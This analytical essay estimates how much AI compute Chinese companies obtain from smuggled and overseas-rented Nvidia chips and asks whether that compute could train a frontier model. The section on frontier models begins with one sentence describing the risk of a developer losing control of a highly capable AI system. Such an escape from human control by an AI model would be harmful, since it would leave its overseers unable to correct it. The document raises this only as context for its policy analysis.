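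The Norwegian deal is much smaller, but it shows how easily a Chinese customer can escape notice. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that the British cloud company Nscale rented more than 2,000 B200s to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An investor could have read these papers without learning that the client Nscale depended on was Chinese.

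Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. He does not say how much compute they obtained, and some may have obtained none.

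Alibaba's overseas rentals are the largest gap in the estimate. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were both training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Neither that report nor Megaspeed's contracts with an Alibaba subsidiary provide a basis for an H100e figure for Alibaba.

In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, which they loaded onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. That would be about 2,400 chips if each server had eight. Carrying the data by hand avoided a long internet transfer that might have attracted attention, so anyone monitoring large data flows between China and Malaysia would have missed the project.

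Without Johor and Alibaba, the deals in the table total about 138,000 H100e. Only about 11,000 of those, in Norway and Indonesia, were clearly in use when reporters described them. Adding Johor at its full eventual size raises the total to about 763,000. Counting Johor at half its eventual size would lower the total by more than 300,000 H100e, over twice what all the other counted deals contribute.

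### Why no provider or agency publishes the total

Cloud companies already have most of the data needed for a better count. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can track each customer's compute use through ordinary billing. They wouldn't need to inspect the customer's models or data. If every provider reported the chip-hours it sold to companies headquartered in China, a regulator could add them up and convert them to H100e.

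Cloud providers have not been required to report how much compute they rent to Chinese companies. The Biden administration proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud providers in January 2024, but the requirement never came into force. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, writes that if providers track the figure, they do not share it with the public or, as far as she knows, with the US government.

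Cloud companies have commercial reasons not to disclose how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. Disclosing a large Chinese business would show competitors which customers to pursue and might encourage Congress to restrict the trade. Some providers may also not know the amount. A bill made out to Spring in Singapore does not show that ByteDance owns the company, and a Chinese developer can spread its work over several providers so that no single one sees the total. Tan adds that anonymous shell companies can hide who owns a customer. Billing records would therefore give a good count of chip-hours but a less reliable count of Chinese customers, unless providers also checked ownership.

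Contract values are a poor guide to how much compute a company rents. At the $1.95 per H100e per hour that Epoch AI used for Anthropic, Tencent's $1.2 billion contract would rent about 70,000 H100e for one year or 14,000 for five. The actual number is about 37,500. An outsider who knew only the price could be wrong by roughly a factor of two or more in either direction, depending on the contract length they assumed.

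The US government began to examine the problem in the summer of 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, a practice the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to. BIS announced its rule on remote access in November but did not quantify the computing power involved, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026). BIS may have a confidential figure, but outside researchers have to estimate one from press reports and chip sales.

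### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects, giving each a range of possible sizes. The range was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count reporters had confirmed, and wide for Oracle's Johor cluster, the largest source of uncertainty. ChinaTalk included projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia, then used tender documents and other reports to add ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It multiplied the result by a factor meant to cover undiscovered rentals. Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

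The factor for undiscovered rentals, like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, adjusts for what hasn't been found, and the evidence for it is about as weak. As a made-up example, if known projects total 600,000 H100e, a factor of 1.2 gives 720,000 and a factor of 2 gives 1.2 million. The public record doesn't show which factor is closer to the truth. ChinaTalk itself calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties" and says that smaller cloud companies are the least understood part of the market. Its staff have heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing these companies for capacity, but they don't know how many of the companies agreed.

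The estimate is also hard to date because it covers the possible compute at each site, and some of the largest sites were still growing. If the draws for Johor included chips that Oracle had not yet installed, the median overstates the compute in use in early 2026. The median may still be a fair guide to what Chinese companies would have had a year later if the law had stayed the same.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e of compute, including rented chips. A colleague separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. This agreement supports the total, but it is weak evidence about how much is rented. If Chinese companies rented only 500,000 H100e, the total would fall to 2.3 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

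### King's lower and upper bounds

In May 2026, Cassia King looked for the smallest and largest amounts of rented compute that the public evidence allows, rather than a central estimate. Her lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that journalists and other researchers have reported. For her upper bound, about 9 million H100e, she began with all the AI chips that Epoch AI believes the leading American designers sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

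| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All chips sold, 2022–2025 | About 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services | About 16 million |
| Remove compute set aside for American frontier developers | About 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's remaining customers | About 9 million |

Anyone in the world could rent the remaining compute commercially. Chinese companies share it with banks, universities, software start-ups and every other business that runs AI in the cloud. The 9 million figure is the number of chips that King could not rule out, so it would equal Chinese use only if all those other customers rented nothing.

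The cost alone makes 9 million H100e implausible. At $1.95 per H100e per hour, renting that many for a year would cost about $154 billion, and even at half that price it would cost $77 billion. ByteDance, probably the largest Chinese buyer, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed the sales, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed in TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. By the same method, King's lower bound would cost about $11 billion a year and ChinaTalk's median about $18 billion, which a few very large companies could afford.

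King agrees that the truth is probably near her lower bound, provided the press reports are accurate. Her upper bound is still useful because it shows how small a share of the market Chinese companies would need to rent. They would reach 670,000 H100e with about 7% of the available chips, and ChinaTalk's median with about 11%. Neither share would stand out in a provider's accounts unless the provider listed customers by nationality.

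Both bounds are somewhat uncertain. The lower bound relies on press reports, and some of the reported deals are for chips that will come online later. The upper bound counts only chips sold through the end of 2025, and more have become available to rent since then. Companies that King excluded because they don't sell cloud services might also rent out spare chips. Errors like these could shift the bounds somewhat, but 9 million would still not be a reasonable estimate of Chinese use.

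King writes that renting could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute, which implies that China has no more than about 1.1 million H100e at home. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million there, made up of lawful imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips. Against that larger base, King's estimate of 670,000 rented H100e would add only 37%, and ChinaTalk's higher estimate of 1.03 million would add 56%.

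### Estimates from late 2026

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e abroad that year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports the main figures. The institute put China's total compute at 4.6 million H100e, up from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million earlier in the year. Rented compute makes up about 23% of the institute's total, compared with 36% of ChinaTalk's.

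The two estimates of rented compute are surprisingly close, since new data centres opened during 2026 and rentals should have grown between one estimate and the next. ChinaTalk may have included capacity that was not yet running, or the institute may have been more cautious about undiscovered deals. The closeness could also be chance, because ChinaTalk's interval is wide. The agreement does not justify treating 1 million as a precise figure.

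The institute expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. That increase of 1.8 million would have been more than 40% of the growth in China's compute. But the forecast predates the November rule, so it is better evidence of what Chinese companies might have rented under the old law than of what they will rent.

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia was linked to China through known owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% of capacity had Chinese links. These shares do not convert directly into H100e, because they cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and a Chinese-linked owner can have customers from anywhere. Still,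 they make it unlikely that the few deals with published chip counts are close to a complete list.

Garcia Herrero also reports that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. If that share applies to the institute's figure of 1 million H100e, about 670,000 would be in the region and 330,000 elsewhere. The deals in Norway and Japan account for little more than 40,000 of those 330,000. Reporters have therefore not described the locations or contracts for most of the compute that Chinese companies are thought to rent outside Southeast Asia.

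Fifteen Chinese banks had already pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, 64% of the total, which implies a loan of nearly $30 billion. Garcia Herrero says the money was reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. At the price of the Aolani cluster, $30 billion would buy more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, or about 1 million H100e. The real number would be much lower, because a data centre developer also has to pay for land, buildings and power, and a foreign company would normally buy the chips. Even so, a loan of that size makes the institute's forecast of rapid growth more credible.

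Rentals may also have jumped just before the rule took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a 12 November Reuters story based on three unnamed sources. They said some Chinese companies had contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. Smaller AI developers were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. The rule took effect a week later, which left little time to sign large contracts and even less to install new chips.

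## What leaked compute adds and who can use it

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips provided about half of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The rest came from lawfully imported chips and chips that Chinese companies designed themselves. The table gives the estimate for each part.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of China's total |
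|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

H20s make up about half of the lawful imports. China bought nearly 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e. Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether they perform as well in practice as on paper.

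### Half of China's compute, 7% of the world's

The leaks total 1.48 million H100e, or 52% of China's compute. They equal only about 7% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the world's leading chip designers had sold by then. The two percentages differ so much because China has so little of the world's compute.

The 52% measures how much Chinese companies depend on the leaks. Without them, these companies would have had 1.36 million H100e, less than half their actual total, unless they had made up some of the loss with more Chinese chips. The 7% is more relevant to the balance between China and everyone else. The rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China with the leaks, and would have about fourteen times as much without them. The leaks therefore more than halve China's disadvantage, but it remains very large. Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch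 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which is more than China's total including the leaks.

Whether a Chinese developer has enough compute for a particular project depends on the absolute amount of compute and how much of it one developer can use at once, so neither percentage is enough to determine this.

The 52% is also very uncertain. The two leaks would make up 37% of China's compute if both were at the bottom of ChinaTalk's ranges, and 70% if both were at the top. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, changes the result only slightly, to 55% of China's compute and 8% of the world's. Estimates of the compute physically inside China are better supported. ChinaTalk's figures put it at about 9% of the world's total, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate about 10% since 2022, including the chips China makes.

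### Checking the total against demand

Nick Corvino's separate demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk also came to 2.8 million H100e, but it is much weaker confirmation than it sounds.

Corvino estimated that running China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services takes 237,000 H100e working continuously. Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night, so he divided by a utilisation rate of 55% and got 431,000. For training, he started with the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half because he suspects Chinese developers of underreporting, and estimated how many such runs all Chinese developers carry out. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 128,000 H100e if the chips train for four months a year. Together, the two estimates give a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.

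The 2.8 million figure is 558,000 divided by 20%, Corvino's guess at the share of all China's AI chips that are in use at a given moment. The others might be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino himself calls this sensitivity "dire".

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs, and the 20% rate covers the same idleness. On average over the year, about 237,000 chips are running inference and 34,000 are training models. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, roughly what China would have with no leaks. The demand estimate makes it hard to believe that China has far fewer than a million H100e, but it can't confirm that the leaked compute exists.

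Corvino's minimum of 558,000 H100e is well below the 1.36 million that China has without leaked compute, so Chinese companies could in principle have run all of this work on legally acquired and Chinese-made chips. He thinks they are short of compute for training, which needs their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

### What licensed H200s and Huawei added in 2026

The licensed H200s could have made the leaks much less important, but few of them reached the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e because it differs from the H100 mainly in memory. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, each allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200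 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If five companies eventually received that many each, the deliveries would have added 50,000 H100e, increasing China's total by less than 2%.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to rely less on American chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. They would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

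That number, which came from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, which would be about 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, and it had delivered very few before that. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong were still unsold or the stockpile was smaller than reported.

Prices in China suggest that good training chips were still scarce. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally, for over $35 billion. Even if each card had a tenth of an H100's computing power, the order would add 300,000 H100e of lawful compute, though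 Nvidia has not reported delivering the cards.

Huawei has added far more compute than the H200s have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is nearly as much compute as all the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, which took several years to accumulate. But Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

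Some of Huawei's production depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. AI chips need this memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. In Epoch AI's breakdown, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory. These are mostly the 910C, which is faster than its successor, the 950, so they account for about 40% of the year's H100e. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Counting all of Huawei's production as domestic therefore somewhat overstates what China could make if the controls worked perfectly.

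The Institute for Progress's estimate of rented compute and the estimates for smuggling add up to 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e of leaked compute. That is about a third of the institute's 4.6 million total for China in late 2026, down from half. Leaked compute's share of the world total has fallen faster. Nvidia's 2026 production alone exceeds everything the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, so a leak that stayed at 1.5 million H100e would be less than 4% of the world's compute by the end of 2026.

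### How much one developer can gather

No Chinese company can use anything close to the national total. Corvino's training pool of 128,000 H100e must be shared among five major developers, ten middling ones, five with state or military links, and companies building video models and self-driving cars. A developer with a fifth of the pool would have about 26,000.

Smuggled chips are probably the most scattered part of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that a typical vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year, so a buyer who wanted 50,000 would need a year's output from about thirty vendors. A large diversion could supply more at once, but few have occurred. Renting makes it much easier to get a lot of compute in one place, because the data centre's owner assembles the cluster before the customer arrives. ByteDance's site in Johor could eventually give one developer more compute than ChinaTalk's median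 estimate for all the smuggled chips in China.

Some Chinese chips are concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. It has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

A developer also can't combine whatever chips it can find into one large, tightly synchronised cluster, because chips from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). It can still run experiments, evaluations and finished models on the leftover chips and keep its largest uniform cluster for the main training run.

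Repairs are a problem mainly for smuggled chips, because customers who rent chips can leave repairs to the data centre. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doesn't know how well other engineers can. In a large training run, one failed machine can hold up thousands of others, so poor repairs reduce usable compute by more than the broken chips' own share. ChinaTalk's total also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

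Power shortages are more local. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that most of the licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. A typical Nvidia fleet gets 945 H100e from each megawatt, so 600,000 H100e would need more than 600 megawatts. Huawei's chips need more power for the same computing speed. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, about half as much as the Nvidia fleet.

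The greatest loss comes from networking and software. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers eight to ten times as much training work as a Huawei 910C, although it is only a little over three times as fast in H100e. Per H100e, then, the 910C does between a third and two-fifths as much training work as the GB300. If the same discount applied to all of China's own chips, the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count would shrink to between 300,000 and 370,000, and the leaks would make up about two-thirds of China's training capacity instead of half. This adjustment is rough because the ratio comes from one modeled comparison of two chips, but it is fairly clear that leaked compute matters more for training than its share of the total suggests.

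Chinese chips can nevertheless train a large model. The delivery company Meituan reported training LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the final run took about 10^25 FLOP and perhaps 33 days. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. If they were 910Bs, the cluster had only about as much computing power as 17,000 H100s.

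### Training on rented chips

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending signals between China and a foreign data centre. If that were right, rented chips, the largest part of the leak, would be of little use for building models.

If the chips are all in one building in Malaysia, their distance from a developer in Beijing doesn't slow training, because the chips exchange results with each other. The developer only has to send the training data once, issue instructions and collect the finished model, and a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter for any of these.

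A reader made this point in a comment on ChinaTalk's article and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data were probably the bigger barrier. The first half of the reply has more evidence behind it than the second. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia in 2025, and the engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives also went there to train a model. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government has since said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models.

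Limits on exporting data probably constrain training on private user data more than training on public text. Language models learn mostly from public text and code, which contain few private records of Chinese users. LongCat was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text. At about four bytes each, that is 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in a day and a half. A company that wanted to train on its customers' conversations, or on what they watch and buy, would have much more reason to worry about the law. ByteDance and Alibaba hold a lot of this data, so the limits could affect them more than they affect Moonshot or DeepSeek. The suitcases are evidence that data can leave China, but they don't establish whether that transfer was legal.

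### What several sites can do together

Distance becomes a problem when a developer splits one training run between sites, for example between smuggled chips in China and rented ones in Malaysia. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, and a step takes seconds. Sending one byte for each of the 2.8 trillion parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 37 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line and nearly four minutes over a line ten times as fast. The limit is bandwidth, the amount of data the line can carry per second, much more than latency.

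One way to reduce the bandwidth needed between sites is to let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and merge the copies only occasionally. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a refined version of this method in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) to cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold for billion-parameter models, with similar quality.

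Each site still has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training needs perhaps ten bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store intermediate values as well as the model. For Kimi K3 that is 28 terabytes, which would take at least 350 H100s to hold, and a site would need many more to train at a useful speed. The method could therefore join a few large clusters, but it couldn't combine twenty server rooms with fifty chips each to train a model of that size.

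Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across separate sites. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Cunningham points out that most of the time goes into producing the attempts, which separate copies of the model can generate independently. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on computers volunteered by contributors around the world.

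A Chinese developer could therefore do the initial training on Blackwells abroad and generate the attempts on Huawei chips at home. It would have to send updated parameters to the Huawei chips and the generated text back. The 2025 results show that the methods work, but not how efficient they would be on the largest models, since Kimi K3 has almost ninety times as many parameters as INTELLECT-2.

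### What DeepSeek trained its models on

DeepSeek has tried both Chinese and leaked chips. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 lawfully sold H800s. It then tried Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on them, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the model.

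In December 2025, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Intermediaries had allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean pre-training on trillions of tokens, the later refinement, which takes much less compute, or both. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that DeepSeek had refined a model on Huawei chips, while Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. According to a leaked transcript,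 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 Blackwells. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek could plausibly run its services and do much of the refining on these chips, but that nothing shows it used them for pre-training.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, gave technical evidence that V4 began training on Blackwell chips. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of that pattern survive training. Will DePue, who wrote the report, searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting conditions for ones that reproduced the traces in published models. The smaller version, V4-Flash, matched a B200 or B300, and the larger V4-Pro matched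 a GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips.

The best matches for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, whereas chance alone should produce a match of about 8 in a search of that size. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It found no trace of Nvidia chips in LongCat 2.0, which fits Meituan's account.

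But the fingerprint shows only what kind of chip generated a model's initial numbers. A developer could generate them on a Blackwell and train on something else, although it is hard to see why anyone would. The method also doesn't show where the chips were, so it can't distinguish smuggled Blackwells from rented ones, which DeepSeek could lawfully have used abroad at the time. Nvidia sells GB200s and GB300s mainly in racks of 72, which are harder to smuggle than servers of eight. That makes renting somewhat more plausible for V4-Pro than for V4-Flash, but this is only a guess.

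The number of chips was small in either case. DePue estimates that V4-Pro's final run took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The central estimate for V4-Pro is equivalent to about 5,000 to 6,300 H100e, or little more than 1% of ChinaTalk's median for smuggled compute. The several thousand smuggled chips reported by *The Information* would have been enough for the final run.

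Three other developers, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, have released models that show signs of training on Blackwell chips. If their final training runs and DeepSeek's had all happened at the same time, they would have taken between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells, or at most 23,000 H100e. Cunningham thinks a final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. At one fifth, developing all these models would have taken at most 115,000 H100e, only about 8% of the leaked compute.

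## Whether leaked compute is enough to train a frontier model

A developer could cause a catastrophe by training a system more capable than any before it and then losing control of it. American companies are likely to build such a system first, using chips they bought or rented lawfully, and export controls do not stop them. Leaked compute therefore matters to this risk only if it lets a developer in China build such a system too. Nobody knows how many FLOP that would take, so the natural benchmark is a frontier training run, assuming that a system dangerous in this way will first appear at the frontier.

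### How large frontier runs have become

The largest training run that outsiders have estimated is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A year earlier, the largest known runs used roughly a tenth as much. Epoch AI counts Meta's Llama 3 405B among them, with around twice the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, which could supply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

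There is no firm figure for the compute needed to train a frontier model in late 2026, so it has to be estimated from trends. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. At that rate, the 17 months since Grok 4 would bring the figure to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. Growth may have been slower, though. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which can't keep getting longer indefinitely because a model that trains for too long is built on outdated chips and methods. If the largest run had grown only as fast as chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, it would now take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The actual figure is probably between these two estimates.

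The size of the largest data centres fits that range. If the 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger site are 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, then Colossus 2 holds nearly 1.2 million H100e.

| Cluster | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chips for Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Meta's largest cluster, late 2024 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
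| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.2 million | 3.6 × 10^27 |

These figures are upper limits. SpaceX, for example, rents out some of its capacity, and a model released in November 2026 must have started training when the sites were smaller. That growth is a reason to doubt the top of the range for models already released, but not for runs now under way.

### The rest of the compute bill

Developing a frontier model takes more compute than the final training run alone. Before committing a cluster for months, a developer trains many smaller models to compare designs and data mixtures, and some of its larger runs fail. Using existing models to write or filter part of the training data also takes compute, as does reinforcement learning.

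Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget, roughly 900,000 H100e, on research and training, and the other half on serving users. Ninety days of that research compute would supply about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for more than five runs the size of Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. Epoch AI tested this by comparing what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on compute with the cost of the final runs for models they released one quarter later.

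If the final training run takes a fifth of the compute used to develop a model, as Cunningham suggests, developing a model like Grok 4 takes about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy 200,000 H100e for a year. Developing a model at today's frontier would occupy between 800,000 and 2 million H100e for a year.

The leading developers have fleets of that size. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, including the chips that serve users.

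| Developer | Compute (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI published its own power capacity, but the figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI may be biased about a rival's size. Google hasn't said how much of its compute goes to DeepMind, so Epoch AI guessed that the share is around half.

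The fleets have since grown a great deal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. At $1.50 to $1.95 per H100e per hour, $10 billion would rent 2.3 to 3 million H100e for the quarter. Anthropic alone therefore probably uses more compute than the 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e of smuggled and rented chips available to all of China.

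### What the leaked chips could train

Three amounts of compute cover most of what a Chinese developer might put into one run, though some are less plausible than others. The smallest is 33,000 H100e, which is 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute and slightly more than the 26,000 that a large Chinese developer would have if it held a fifth of Corvino's estimated training pool. The second is the 90,000 H100e that ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani in Malaysia would have. The largest is all the smuggled compute in Epoch AI's median estimate, 660,000 H100e. The table compares 90 days of training on each with a frontier training run, taken to be 5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2024, 5 × 10^26 for 2025 and 2–5 × 10^27 for late 2026.

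| Chips in the run | FLOP in 90 days | Relative to 2024 | Relative to 2025 | Relative to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2 times | 20% | 2–5% |
| 90,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 6 times | 55% | 6–14% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 40 times | 4 times | 40–100% |

Any of the three would have been enough for a frontier training run in 2024. By 2025 the 33,000 chips were clearly too few. The rented cluster fell short by a factor of about two, which a determined developer could have made up by training for 160 days instead of 90 or by using 8-bit numbers. Today neither adjustment is enough. Reaching even 2 × 10^27 FLOP would take 90,000 H100e nearly two years, and by then the frontier would have advanced again.

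Only the full 660,000 smuggled chips could match a frontier training run today, and even they would barely reach the low end of the range of compute such runs use. They are also too scattered for anyone to pool.

Rented compute comes closer to being enough. Oracle's site in Johor could eventually give ByteDance about 625,000 H100e in one cluster, or 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A training run of that size would have been at the frontier in early 2026 and might barely qualify now. But there are no reports that Oracle has installed anything like that number, and ByteDance would need other chips to run experiments and serve its users. Leaked compute could therefore conceivably support a single frontier run, but the evidence that it could sustain a frontier developer is much weaker.

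### How fast the leak must grow to keep up

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the total stock has grown at almost the same rate, 2.6-fold in a year. The next table extends that rate from the end of 2025, when leaked compute totaled 1.48 million H100e.

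| End of year | World compute (H100e) | Share of an unchanged leak | Leak needed to keep its 2025 share (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 7.4% | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | 52 million | 2.8% | 3.8 million |
| 2027 | 135 million | 1.1% | 10 million |

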